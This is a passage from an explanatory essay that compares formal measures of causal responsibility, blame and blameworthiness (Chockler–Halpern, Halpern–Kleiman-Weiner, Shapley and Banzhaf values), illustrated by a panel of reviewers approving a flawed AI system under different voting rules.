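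### Why the degrees do not add up to one

When all five reviewers approve, their degrees of responsibility add up to 5 under rule A, 5/3 under rule B and 1 under rule C. Under rule B, the sum is 2 if one reviewer blocks and 3 if two do. The sum under rule C is 1 because every reviewer must block to prevent the harm, so the shortfall equals the number of approvers.

So the degree cannot serve as a share. If a court awarded the injured user $300,000 and charged each reviewer that sum multiplied by their degree, the user would collect $1.5 million under rule A and $500,000 under rule B. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), which adapts the measure to incidents among AI agents, states that its degrees are not shares and need not sum to one. Dividing a total is a different task, for which there are rules such as the Shapley value. Several people can reasonably each have a degree of 1. If a vault opens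 only when two people turn their keys, neither can reduce their responsibility for the theft by pointing out that the other key was also necessary.

A degree of 1/3 does not mean that there is a one in three chance that the approval caused the injury. Chockler and Halpern assume that the votes and the rule are known, and on the original definition the approval certainly was a cause. The degree also differs from the chance of being pivotal. Suppose that, before a vote under rule B, each of a reviewer's four colleagues has a probability p of blocking, independently of the others. The reviewer is pivotal if exactly two of them block, which has probability 6p²(1 − p)². This is 37.5% if p is one half and about 0.06% if p is one in a hundred. If all five then approve, the reviewer's degree is 1/3 in both cases.

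### What the count leaves out

Because the degree ignores how likely each change was, it can reverse the order one would expect. Suppose that on one panel under rule B, one reviewer has blocked and the others have never blocked anything in twenty years. An approver on that panel has a degree of 1/2, since only one more colleague would have had to change. On a second panel nobody blocked, but two reviewers drafted objections and withdrew them an hour before the vote. The other three each have a degree of 1/3, although their votes came much closer to deciding the outcome. Ranking contingencies by normality helps only a little, because a ranking can only admit or exclude a contingency. It cannot count an unlikely change as, say, three ordinary ones.

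The degree doesn't depend on how many ways a reviewer could have become pivotal, either. Suppose three blocks are needed to prevent the harm and everyone approves. On a panel of three, a reviewer becomes pivotal only if both colleagues block. On a panel of five, any of six pairs of colleagues could make the reviewer pivotal by blocking, and on a panel of twenty, any of 171 pairs could. The degree is 1/3 in each case. Measures of voting power, which count such combinations, would give these panels different values.

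Each change also counts as one, whatever its size. In the polluted river case, the smaller polluter has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 under the original definition if the larger could have dumped, say, 79 kilograms instead of 100. That cut of 21 kilograms counts as one change, as would a cut of 80.

The formula 1/(k + 1) is a convention. Any formula that starts at 1 and falls as k grows ranks the approvals in the same order. One alternative is 1/2ᵏ, which halves the degree with each additional change. It can be read as the chance that k particular colleagues would all have voted differently if each had decided by tossing a coin.

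| Case | k | 1/(k + 1) | 1/2ᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A, all approve | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rule B, all approve | 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Rule C, all approve | 4 | 1/5 | 1/16 |
| Election won 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 1/32 |

Counting changes gives no reason to prefer one column over the other. We can therefore safely say that an approver has a higher degree of responsibility under rule B than under rule C, but not that the degree is five-thirds as high. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) likewise claims only that the measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility, which would support the order but not the ratios.

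Chockler and Halpern consider their definition reasonable, but they deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and alternatives, both of which seem necessary for moral judgment. They mention President Truman, who was without question partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether his decision was morally wrong depends on what else he could have done and what would have followed, and the degree of responsibility doesn't measure either. A reviewer who approved a system because the only alternative was more dangerous has the same degree of responsibility as one who approved it to please the boss.

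### How the model changes the count

An event can be a cause in two models of the same case but have a different degree of responsibility in each. In the simplest model of the rock-throwing case, Suzy's degree is 1/2, because it takes one change, removing Billy's throw, to make the outcome depend on hers. Chockler and Halpern find that her degree is 1 in the better model, which has a variable for whether each rock hits. In that model, the outcome depends on her throw if Billy's rock is held at its actual miss, which doesn't change the value of any variable.

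That result relies on the strange world in which Billy's accurate throw misses. Chockler and Halpern therefore also consider a list of allowable settings, which would exclude that world. Suzy's degree of responsibility then returns to 1/2, the figure their introduction gives for the story. So the degree depends on both the choice of variables and which combinations of their values an analyst allows.

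Panels have the same problem. Suppose that the reviewers vote in turn under rule C and the company releases the system at the first approval. In a model that records which approval the company acted on, the first reviewer's degree is 1 if we may suppose that the company ignored the later approvals. Otherwise, we have to suppose that the other four reviewers blocked, and the degree is 1/5. This difference is as large as the one between rule A and rule C when the reviewers vote simultaneously.

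Even adding a harmless record of the vote to the model can change the degree of responsibility. Under rule B with five approvals, each reviewer's degree is 1/3. If the model also records whether the release rested on exactly five, four or three approvals, the degree rises to 1, because one can hold the variable for "exactly four" at its actual value of 0, and a single block then stops the release. That combination is plainly unreasonable, since it requires four approvals that do not count as four, and excluding it brings the degree back to 1/3. So one cannot apply the formula mechanically to whatever variables an incident log contains.

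Influence between reviewers changes the count in a more defensible way. Suppose that under rule B reviewers 2 and 3 copy reviewer 1. Reviewer 1's degree is then 1, because changing that one vote produces three blocks. Reviewer 2's degree is 1/2, because if reviewer 1 blocks, reviewer 3 follows and reviewer 2's vote decides the outcome. Had reviewer 2 voted independently, the degree would have been only 1/3. For reviewers 4 and 5, the degree depends on the version of AC2. Under the original version, reviewer 1 can block and reviewer 2 can follow while reviewer 3's vote is held at approval. This requires one change and gives reviewer 4 a degree of 1/2. The updated version does not permit this, because without the hold on reviewer 3 the release would fail however reviewer 4 voted. Two changes are then needed, so the degree is 1/3.

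Suppose next that reviewer 1 is a safety board of three engineers who decide by majority, and all three favor approval. The model can have one variable for the board's vote, or one for each engineer's vote, with all three feeding directly into the rule for release. In the three-variable model, two engineers have to change their votes to reverse the board's vote.

Under rule C, reviewer 2 becomes pivotal only if everyone else blocks. If the board is one variable, this takes four changes, so reviewer 2's degree of responsibility is 1/5. If each board member is a separate variable, it takes five changes, one each by reviewers 3, 4 and 5 and two by engineers on the board, so the degree is 1/6. With a nine-member board, five members would have to change, bringing the total to eight and the degree to 1/9. An engineer on the three-person board becomes pivotal if the other four reviewers and one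 fellow engineer block, which also takes five changes.

| | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 2, with the board as one variable | 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Reviewer 2, with the engineers listed | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Each engineer on the board | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Under rule A, the board as a whole has a degree of 1, but none of its members has more than 1/2. The advantage of giving everyone a veto therefore applies only to whoever casts the vote. If a company kept unanimous sign-off but replaced each reviewer with a committee, no individual would be fully responsible for a unanimous approval.

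Reviewer 2's drop under rule C is harder to accept, since nothing about reviewer 2 has changed. An analyst can avoid it by keeping the board's vote in the model alongside its members and allowing that vote to be changed directly, so that the board again counts as one change. This is reasonable if the board acts as a body with a single duty to check the system, but less so if the engineers read the file separately and only pool their votes. The analyst should choose based on how the panel works, before seeing which reviewer the choice favors. Du and Chen deal with a related problem by making an agent's grade independent of how it divides its output among several messages, but that does not help with a committee of different people.

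### The count under the modified definition

The formula belongs to the original definition, whereas Halpern's modified definition permits only actual values in a contingency. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, a proposal for investigating harm by groups of AI agents, conclude that 1/(k + 1) does not apply there, because k counts new values and there are none to count. They report the number of agents or events that one has to hold fixed, and they describe this as a different measure and not as a degree of responsibility. Du and Chen use the same modified definition and come to the opposite conclusion. They give a cause the grade

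1/(size of the cause + size of the witness)

where the witness is the set of variables held at their actual values. An agent gets the highest grade of any cause to which it contributed. Du and Chen say that this recovers the old 1/(k + 1).

Halpern's 2015 paper contains no formula for the degree, but its proof that parts of causes are causes under the older definitions bears directly on the dispute. Under rule B, the approvals of reviewers 1, 2 and 3 form a joint cause. To show that reviewer 1's approval is a cause under the original definition, the proof moves the other two approvals into the contingency and changes them to blocks. Those two votes are what k counts. Under the modified definition, they are still changed, but as part of the cause instead of the contingency.

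Sardianos and colleagues are therefore right that the old k cannot be used unchanged, because it would be 0 for every cause and the formula would give each a degree of 1. But the degree still has a counterpart under the modified definition. If b reviewers have blocked, the smallest joint cause contains m − b approvals, and dividing 1 by its size gives 1/(m − b), as before. Halpern evidently expected the modified definition and the degree to work together, since he suggests that degrees of responsibility and blame may be the best way to handle the polluted river under that definition.

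Du and Chen's formula gives the same result as the 2004 count for the panel, where nothing has to be held fixed and the witness is empty, but the two can differ. In the better model of the rocks, Suzy's throw is a cause by itself, and the witness consists of one variable, whether Billy's rock hits. Du and Chen's formula gives her 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The 2004 count gives her 1, because it doesn't count holding a variable at its actual value as a change.

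| Case | Degree as in Chockler and Halpern | Grade as in Du and Chen | Number held fixed, as in Sardianos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule B, all approve | 1/3 | 1/3 | no value for a single approval |
| The same, with the number of approvals recorded | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Suzy, in the better model | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The number held fixed has no value in the first row because holding colleagues to the approvals they gave never makes a single approval decisive. This number counts how many backups one has to prevent from acting before the event makes a difference. It is useful where another agent would have stepped in, but it cannot replace the degree of responsibility for reviewers who all voted at once.

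*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* already counts variables held fixed. It attributes its definition to Chockler and Halpern but takes k to be the size of the smallest witness, which includes variables held at their actual values as well as those that change. Under this definition, Suzy's degree in the better model is also 1/2, the expected figure, without a list of allowable settings. However, the definition gives 1/2 for the recorded vote, where the panel should give 1/3. It is best regarded as a revised measure that agrees with the 2004 one on simple panels.

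There is also a reason to base the degree on the modified definition. Under the original definition, people who voted against a candidate can be almost as responsible for that candidate's victory as people who voted for them. In the three-candidate election that A wins by 17 votes to 2 and 0, the original definition counts even a vote for B as a cause of A's victory. One of B's voters becomes pivotal if eight of A's supporters switch to C, which gives a degree of 1/9. One of A's supporters becomes pivotal if seven others switch to B, which gives 1/8. Under the modified definition, A's supporters still have a degree of 1/8, because the smallest joint cause consists of eight of their votes, but B's voters have a degree of 0.

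### How hard the degree is to compute

For a panel of interchangeable reviewers, the formula 1/(m − b) gives the degree of responsibility immediately, but an arbitrary model may require a search through many contingencies. Under the original definition, deciding whether an event is a cause is NP-complete if every variable has only two values, so no known method is fast in all cases, although one can check a proposed contingency quickly. If variables can have more values, the problem is complete for a harder class, Σ₂ᴾ. Finding the degree takes a little more work than deciding causation, because one also has to find the smallest k. Chockler and Halpern show that, given a procedure that answers any NP question (or Σ₂ᴾ question in the general case) in one step, one can find the degree with a number of questions proportional to the logarithm of the model's size. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues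 show that the updated definition changes the difficulty of computing both causes and degrees, and they place the problem of deciding causation in a still harder class, D₂ᴾ. According to Halpern, the modified definition lowers that problem to D₁ᴾ, and to NP for a single event. Because Du and Chen search exhaustively, they limit the calculation to the messages that led to the particular harm.

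## Degree of blame and what a reviewer could have known

A reviewer who approves a flawed system because someone forged the test results has the same degree of responsibility as a colleague who saw the flaw and approved anyway. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a second measure, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent could expect to have, given their beliefs before acting.

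Chockler and Halpern represent those beliefs as a set of situations that the agent considers possible, with a probability for each. A situation consists of a model M and background values u, because an agent can be unsure of both. A doctor may not know whether a patient has high blood pressure, or what a drug does to people who have it. For an agent who sets X to x,

degree of blame = Σ Pr(M, u) × (degree of responsibility of X = x in that situation)

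where the sum covers every situation, as it would be once the agent had acted.

Chockler and Halpern use an example from Tim Williamson in which ten excellent marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. Only one rifle has live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which one. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But each of the ten thought there was a 1/10 chance that his shot would kill, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

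If the man with the live bullets had wrongly felt certain that he had blanks, his degree of blame would be 0. If one of the others had wrongly felt certain that he had the live bullets, his degree of blame would be 1, for a death he did not cause. A doctor who gives a patient a drug with a fatal side effect can have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a degree of blame of 0, if the doctor had no idea of the side effect.

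### The panel under rule B

Suppose that a reviewer is sure the system has a harmful flaw but approves it anyway. She thinks that each of her four colleagues will block it with probability 0.2, independently of the others. Under rule B, her degree of blame is the sum of the last column:

| Colleagues who block | Probability | Her degree of responsibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4096 | 1/3 | 0.1365 |
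| 1 | 0.4096 | 1/2 | 0.2048 |
| 2 | 0.1536 | 1 | 0.1536 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.0272 | 0 | 0 |

The total, her degree of blame, is about 0.49. The last row contributes nothing because her colleagues would stop the release without her, so there would be no harm. If she thought there was only a 10% chance that the system was flawed, then because a sound system would injure nobody, her degree of blame would be a tenth as large, about 0.05.

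Her degree of blame depends as much on her opinion of her colleagues as on her opinion of the system. If she is sure that the system has the flaw and that all four colleagues will approve it, her degree of blame is 1/3. As the chance she gives each colleague of blocking it increases, her degree of blame rises to about 0.56 at 37%, then falls to 0.05 at 90%. So a reviewer who knowingly approves a dangerous system has very little blame if she is confident that the others will block it.

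That result depends on using her beliefs before the vote. Chockler and Halpern also consider the expected degree of responsibility after the event, using an example from Glenn Shafer. A farmer's insecticide raises his neighbor's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs the neighbor $300. Before anyone knows whether the neighbor will fall ill, the spraying's expected cost to him is $30. Once he has a cold, the chance that the spraying caused it is 1/3, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3 and the damages are $100.

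The reviewer who trusted her colleagues has a degree of blame of 0.96 if she learns only that the injury happened. She can infer from the injury that at most two colleagues blocked, and given how diligent they are, it was probably exactly two. If she then learns that all five reviewers approved, her degree of blame drops to 1/3, because she now knows the votes and no longer has to average over the possibilities.

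### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Reviewers who read the same test report, or who are copies of one AI model, may all catch a flaw or all miss it. Suppose the reviewer still thinks that each colleague has a 0.2 chance of blocking, but expects that either all four will block or none will. Under rule B, there is a 0.8 chance that nobody else blocks, in which case her degree of responsibility is 1/3, and a 0.2 chance that the release stops without her. Her degree of blame is 0.8 × 1/3, or about 0.27, compared with 0.49 if her colleagues are independent.

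Correlation has the opposite effect under the other two rules. The table gives her degree of blame before the vote and after she learns only that the injury happened:

| | Independent, before | Together, before | Independent, after | Together, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 0.41 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| Rule B | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Rule C | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Under rule A, she is pivotal whenever all four colleagues approve. The chance of this is 41% if they vote independently and 80% if they always vote the same way. Under rule C, she is pivotal only if all four block, and correlation raises the chance of this from 0.16% to 20%. Under rule B, she is pivotal if exactly two block, which can't happen if they always vote the same way.

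Under rule B, correlation lowers the reviewer's blame partly because it makes the harm less likely. If she approves, correlated colleagues have a 20% chance of stopping the release, compared with 2.7% for independent ones. The columns for blame after the injury exclude this effect, and correlation still lowers her blame there from 0.51 to 0.33. But even under rule B, correlation raises her blame before the vote if she thinks each colleague has more than about a 94% chance of blocking.

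These figures treat anything the colleagues have in common as part of the background. If the model has a variable for the test report they all read, the original definition of causation allows an analyst to change the report while holding two of the colleagues' decisions fixed at approval. The reviewer's degree of responsibility when everyone approves is then 1/2, and her degree of blame under rule B is 0.40. Under the updated definition, her degree of blame is still 0.27.

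Correlation from copying is different because the degree of blame depends on who copies whom. A reviewer who is sure of the flaw and knows that two colleagues will copy her vote has a degree of blame of 1 under rule B.

### Whose beliefs count

The doctor's degree of blame is 0 only relative to what the doctor actually believed. A lawyer might argue that the side effect was well documented, and that the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high relative to the beliefs the doctor would then have had. The formula works with either set of beliefs. According to Chockler and Halpern, legal theories have differed on whether to use the agent's actual beliefs before acting, the beliefs the agent should have had, or the agent's beliefs afterwards.

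The choice matters for a reviewer who doesn't read the file. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is flawed, and that reading the file would reveal a flaw 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. With independent colleagues and rule B, her degree of blame for approving, judged by her own beliefs, is:

- about 0.05 if she doesn't read the file;
- about 0.02 if she reads it and finds nothing, because the chance of a flaw is then about 4%;
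- about 0.49 if she reads it and finds the flaw.

Reading the file therefore does not expose a conscientious reviewer to more blame, because she will block the system if she finds a flaw. But a reviewer who intends to approve the system whatever the file contains can cut her blame by about nine-tenths by not reading it. Judging her by what she should have known removes this advantage. If the file revealed the flaw, her degree of blame is then 0.49 whether or not she read it.

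*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) favors this solution for a lazy doctor who did not read a drug's warnings, and also applies it to a drunk driver who thinks he is unlikely to cause an accident and then runs over a pedestrian. It works better for the doctor, because the warnings described patients like the one who died and reading them would have made the danger obvious. The driver underestimates his risk, but the true probability that one drunken trip will kill someone is also low, so correcting his beliefs still leaves him with little blame.

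The same problem arises if we treat not reading the file as a separate act and judge it by what the reviewer believed at the time. Not reading makes a difference only if there is a flaw and the file would reveal it, so its degree of blame is 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.49, or about 0.03. The figure is low because flaws are rare, even when the neglect is plain, so expected contribution to harm is a poor measure of how badly someone neglected a duty.

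It is also hard to say what beliefs a reviewer should have had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that people will disagree widely about a "reasonable" person's probabilities, and suggest studying sets of probabilities instead. If reasonable estimates of the chance of a flaw ran from 5% to 20%, our reviewer's degree of blame would range from about 0.02 to 0.10.

Judging people by the beliefs they were required to hold can even make them responsible for a harm they could not have prevented. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), an AI model decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. If the model decides a case wrongly without flagging it, the paper assigns responsibility to the model and to whoever designed the flagging mechanism, even if the person would have made the same mistake, on the ground that the model should always take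 into account that a person might help. This is a sensible standard of conduct for a reviewer, but breaching it does not necessarily affect the outcome.

### Blameworthiness and the difference an agent expects to make

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's own measure, the degree of blameworthiness, starts from how much an agent believed another available action would have lowered the chance of the harm. For an action a and an alternative a′,

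δ = max(0, Pr(harm if a) − Pr(harm if a′))

In one example, six people will die if the agent doesn't pull a lever. Pulling it lowers one person's chance of dying to 0.2 but cannot save the other five. An agent who doesn't pull the lever has a δ of 0.8 for that person's death and 0 for each of the other five.

The measure then makes an allowance for cost. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but we do not usually blame Bob for Tom's death. With c for the cost of an action,

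degree of blameworthiness = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and cost matters less as N grows. An agent with several alternatives gets the highest value that any of them produces.

If blocking is no more burdensome for a reviewer than approving, her blameworthiness is the probability that her vote will decide whether the harm occurs. Under rule A, this probability equals her degree of blame. Under rule B with independent colleagues, her blameworthiness is 0.15, the probability that exactly two of them block, whereas her degree of blame is 0.49. If her colleagues instead all vote the same way, her blameworthiness is 0 and her degree of blame is 0.27.

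Degree of blame and blameworthiness differ most clearly when the reviewer is certain that all four colleagues will approve. Her degree of blame under rule B is still 1/3, but her blameworthiness is 0 because she believes that blocking would not lower the chance of the injury. If each of the five reviewers is certain that the other four will approve, none of them is blameworthy, although they all knew about the flaw and any three could have stopped the release.

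Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give an example in which fishermen exhaust a fishery. Each expects the others to overfish, so each may have much less than an equal share of the blame, a similar result that they find "somewhat disconcerting". Viewed as a single agent, the fishermen have a blameworthiness close to 1. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) develops this idea by assigning blameworthiness to a group first and then dividing it among the members.

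Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, considers only the responsibility of individuals. He describes a ten-man firing squad in which all the rifles are loaded and each man is sure that the others will shoot. No one man's shot raises the probability of the death, so nobody is responsible under a test based on that probability, a result Beckers calls unacceptable. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees offer a different test, under which an agent is responsible for an outcome they caused if they could have lowered the probability of causing it. Each marksman could have done so by holding his fire.

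But Beckers argues that Braham and van Hees's test gives the wrong result when the action that makes an outcome less likely is also more likely to be a cause of it. In his example, an assassin turns on a switch that guarantees an explosion, which would otherwise have had a 60% chance of happening. Because of the wiring, leaving the switch off would have had a 60% chance of being a cause of the explosion, while turning it on has only a 40% chance. He would not be responsible under that test. Beckers therefore gives priority to the probability of the outcome. On his definition, agents who caused an outcome are responsible for it if they believed that another action would have made it less likely, or would have left it equally likely but made them less likely to be a cause of it.

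This seems right for the panel. A reviewer who is certain that the others will all approve could block without making the injury any more likely, and she would then not be a cause of it, so she is responsible for approving. Beckers calculates the degree of responsibility by adding the difference in the probability of harm to α times the difference in the probability of causing it. For this reviewer, the first difference is 0 and the second is 1, so her degree is α. Beckers does not give α a value, so how responsible she is remains open.

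*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) sets a stricter condition, under which an agent is epistemically responsible only if she knew how to bring about the other outcome. When the votes are simultaneous, each reviewer under rule A knows how to stop the release, but no reviewer under rule B or C can guarantee stopping it alone. The paper calls the outcomes for which nobody meets the condition an "epistemic gap". An outcome can fall into this gap even when the reviewers know everything about the flaw, because none of them has a way to stop the release alone.

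Blameworthiness also differs from degree of blame because it takes cost into account. Suppose that blocking would cost our reviewer 20 units more than approving, perhaps because her manager punishes objections. If N is 100, her blameworthiness under rule B with independent colleagues falls from 0.15 to 0.12, and if N is 25 it falls to 0.03. Her degree of blame is still 0.49. A manager who punishes objections therefore lowers the reviewers' blameworthiness, which is fair to them provided that someone also examines the manager's conduct.

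Both measures depend on which alternatives the model includes. Suppose again that the reviewer is certain her colleagues will approve if she merely votes, but thinks that circulating a warning first has a 60% chance of persuading them to block. Leaving cost aside, her blameworthiness for approving silently is then 0.6, and her degree of blame rises from 1/3 to 0.73. Even if her vote could not have changed the result, she still has to explain why she only voted.

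### Intention

Neither measure captures what the reviewer was trying to achieve, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat intention separately. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action not affected it. In their example, Louis plants a bomb to kill Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, and the bomb will also kill Sibella, who is having lunch with Rufus. Louis would not have planted the bomb if it had no effect on whether Rufus died, but he would have planted it even if it had no effect on Sibella, so he intends only Rufus's death.

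The formal test for intention holds an outcome at the value it would have after the action and checks whether the agent would then prefer to do something else. The agent must also have considered that value possible and liked it at least as much as any other value the action might produce. A surgeon who performs a risky cancer operation in which the patient dies meant to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death, because the surgeon preferred that the patient survive.

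A reviewer who approves a system only to get it released before a deadline intends the release but not the injury. A reviewer who approves it only to please her manager doesn't intend even the release, since she would have voted the same way even if her vote had no effect on it. Both reviewers can have the same degree of blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave blameworthiness and intention as separate parts of moral responsibility because they do not think it is clear how to combine them.

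## Measures based on shares and on the power to prevent

A court that wants to split $300,000 among the five reviewers needs a rule for dividing a fixed sum. It cannot use their degrees of responsibility, because these are not shares. Lloyd Shapley proposed such a rule in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, and several researchers have since used it to divide responsibility for a harm. Instead of dividing responsibility, others hold an agent responsible only if it had the power to prevent the harm. The problem with this approach is that on many panels no single reviewer had that power.

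### Dividing a total

The Shapley value starts from what each possible group could have achieved. For the panel, let v(S) be 1 if the reviewers in group S could have stopped the release by blocking together while everyone else approved, and 0 if they could not. Now imagine the five reviewers switching from approval to a block one at a time, in random order. In every order, exactly one switch stops the release. A reviewer's Shapley value is the proportion of the 120 possible orders in which that switch is theirs. With n reviewers, the formula is

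share of reviewer i = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of reviewers in S and the sum covers every group S that leaves out reviewer i.

Under rule B, the last bracket is 1 only if S has two members. There are six such pairs, each with a weight of 2! × 2!/5! = 4/120, so the share is 24/120, or 1/5. Under rule A only the empty group contributes, and under rule C only the group of all four colleagues does. Each of these groups has a weight of 24/120. Each reviewer therefore has a share of 1/5 under all three rules, and the court charges each $60,000.

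Regardless of order, the Banzhaf index is the proportion of the 16 possible combinations of the four colleagues' votes in which the reviewer would be pivotal. The reviewer is pivotal in one combination under rule A (all four approve), six under rule B (exactly two block) and one under rule C (all four block).

| Measure | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 | How many others would have had to change before this vote decided the outcome? |
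| Shapley value | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | What part of a fixed total falls to this reviewer? |
| Banzhaf index | 1/16 | 6/16 | 1/16 | How often would this vote decide the outcome if each colleague tossed a coin? |

The Banzhaf index is lowest under rule A, even though each of the five approvals was decisive there. It is a poor measure of responsibility for what happened because it measures the power of a seat on the panel before the vote and ignores how anyone voted. A veto has little power in this sense because, if colleagues vote by coin toss, at least one of them will nearly always block anyway. The Shapley value can also be read as a reviewer's chance of being pivotal, if all the colleagues block with the same probability p and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. That chance is exactly 1/5 under each rule.

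Reviewers can each have a share of 1/5 under both rule A and rule C without being equally responsible under the two rules. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) warn against comparing shares between cases in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*. They intend their own measure, which uses the Shapley value, only for comparing agents within one case. Chockler and Halpern's count allows comparisons between cases, so a company could use it to find which voting rule makes its reviewers more responsible, but a court couldn't use it to divide the bill.

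The two measures also change differently when reviewers block the release. Under rule B, if one reviewer blocks, each of the four approvers has a share of 1/4 and a degree of 1/2. If two block, each of the three approvers has a share of 1/3 and a degree of 1. The share rises only because fewer people divide the total. Enlarging a panel lowers each person's share because more people divide the total, even if everyone has a veto. If fifty reviewers could each have stopped the release, each has a share of 2% but a degree of 1.

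Unlike the count, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index change with the size of the panel even if the number of blocks needed stays at three. When everyone approves, the degree of responsibility is 1/3 on panels of three, five and twenty, but the Shapley value falls from 1/3 to 1/5 to 1/20. The Banzhaf index rises from 1/4 to 3/8, then falls to about 0.03%, because exactly two of nineteen colleagues would almost never block if each were equally likely to block or approve.

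Shares are more informative when the reviewers have different powers. Suppose the chair can stop the release alone, and stopping it without the chair takes three of the other four reviewers. If everyone approves, the chair has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 1/3 each. In the random order, the chair's switch stops the release if it comes first, second or third, so the chair's share, or Shapley value, is 3/5 and each of the others has 1/10. The Banzhaf index is 11/16 for the chair and 3/16 for each of the others. The chair is therefore three times as responsible as each colleague when measured by degree of responsibility, and six times as responsible when measured by the Shapley value.

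### When prevention might have failed

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends share-based measures to cases where an agent's best effort might have failed. Two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow. If neither stops, they collide. Car 1 has a 0.2 chance of sliding through even if it brakes, and car 2 has a 0.6 chance. Neither brakes, and they collide.

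To divide responsibility, Mu and Najib calculate the probability of a collision if some of the cars keep to what they did while the others do their best to avoid it:

| Cars that still do not brake | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Car 1 only | 0.6 |
| Car 2 only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

If car 1 is the first to stop cooperating, it raises the risk from 0.12 to 0.6, an increase of 0.48. If it is the second, it raises the risk from 0.2 to 1, an increase of 0.8. Its share is the average of the two increases, 0.64. Car 2's increases are 0.08 and 0.4, so its share is 0.24. Car 1 has the larger share because its brakes were more likely to work.

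The shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that the cars would have collided even if both had braked, and Mu and Najib assign it to nobody. If both cars do brake and still collide, each has a share of 0. This seems right, since a collision caused by bad luck need not be anyone's responsibility.

The same figures fit two reviewers who can each veto a release. Suppose that neither reads the file, but that reviewer 1 would have had an 80% chance of finding the flaw if she had, and reviewer 2 a 40% chance. Their shares are 0.64 and 0.24. If reviewer 1 had let her skills lapse until her chance was also 40%, both shares would be 0.32. The lapse would halve her own share and raise her colleague's by a third. An analyst can prevent this by using the skill she ought to have had, much as a lawyer can judge a doctor by what the doctor ought to have known, but this requires a standard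 of competence from outside the model. Mu and Najib say that they are not trying to formalize moral responsibility.

### Blaming the group first

Under rule B, reviewers who are each certain that the others will approve all have an individual blameworthiness of 0. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* avoids this by looking first at what the whole group could have arranged. Its formula resembles the one for individuals:

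group blameworthiness = δ × (N − added cost) / N

Here δ is how much a feasible arrangement would have lowered the probability of the harm, and the added cost includes the effort of coordinating people. As before, N sets how much cost matters. If several arrangements were possible, the group gets the highest value any of them produces.

How blameworthy a group of fishermen is for exhausting their fishery depends heavily on the cost of coordination. If they have no common language, any agreement would be extremely costly, and the group has almost no blameworthiness. If they could easily have imposed a fine for overfishing, the group is highly blameworthy. What counts is whether they could have had a fine at a reasonable cost, even if they didn't want one.

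The paper then divides the group's blameworthiness among its members according to three conditions:

- Efficiency: the members' amounts add up to the blameworthiness of the whole group.
- Symmetry: renaming the members changes nothing.
- Strong monotonicity: if a member adds at least as much to the blameworthiness of every subgroup in one situation as in another, that member's own amount is at least as high.

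H. P. Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three. Suppose that a meeting would have led all five reviewers to block, at an added cost of 20 units, and that N is 100. The group's blameworthiness is then 0.8. If the reviewers are in the same position, each reviewer's is 0.16 instead of 0.

A worked example in the paper concerns a committee of seven that needs four yes votes to pass a bill everyone agrees should pass. Five members vote no, and it fails. Member 1, who voted no, thought that each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also thought that n members acting together could raise everyone's chance by 5n percentage points through social pressure, at a cost of 100 units per member, and that changing her own vote would cost her 2,000 units. The other members differ from her in one respect each:

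| Member | Difference from member 1 | Group's blameworthiness | Own blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | changing her own vote costs only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | pressure adds only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 4 | pressure costs 150 per member | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| 5 | colleagues start at 40% | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | she voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Each row uses that member's own beliefs, so the figures in the last column aren't shares of a single total. Member 3 thinks pressure would have achieved less. This lowers the group's blameworthiness but slightly raises her own, because her vote matters more when she can do less about the others'. Member 5 is more pessimistic about her colleagues than member 1 and is more blameworthy as a result, whereas the excuse that the others would have approved anyway would make her less blameworthy.

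Member 6 voted the right way but still has some blameworthiness, since she could have helped to persuade the others. Under the count, a reviewer who votes to block a flawed system has a degree of responsibility of 0. A reviewer who files an objection and does nothing more while three colleagues approve the system has a small amount of group blameworthiness. That seems fair if talking to them was part of the job.

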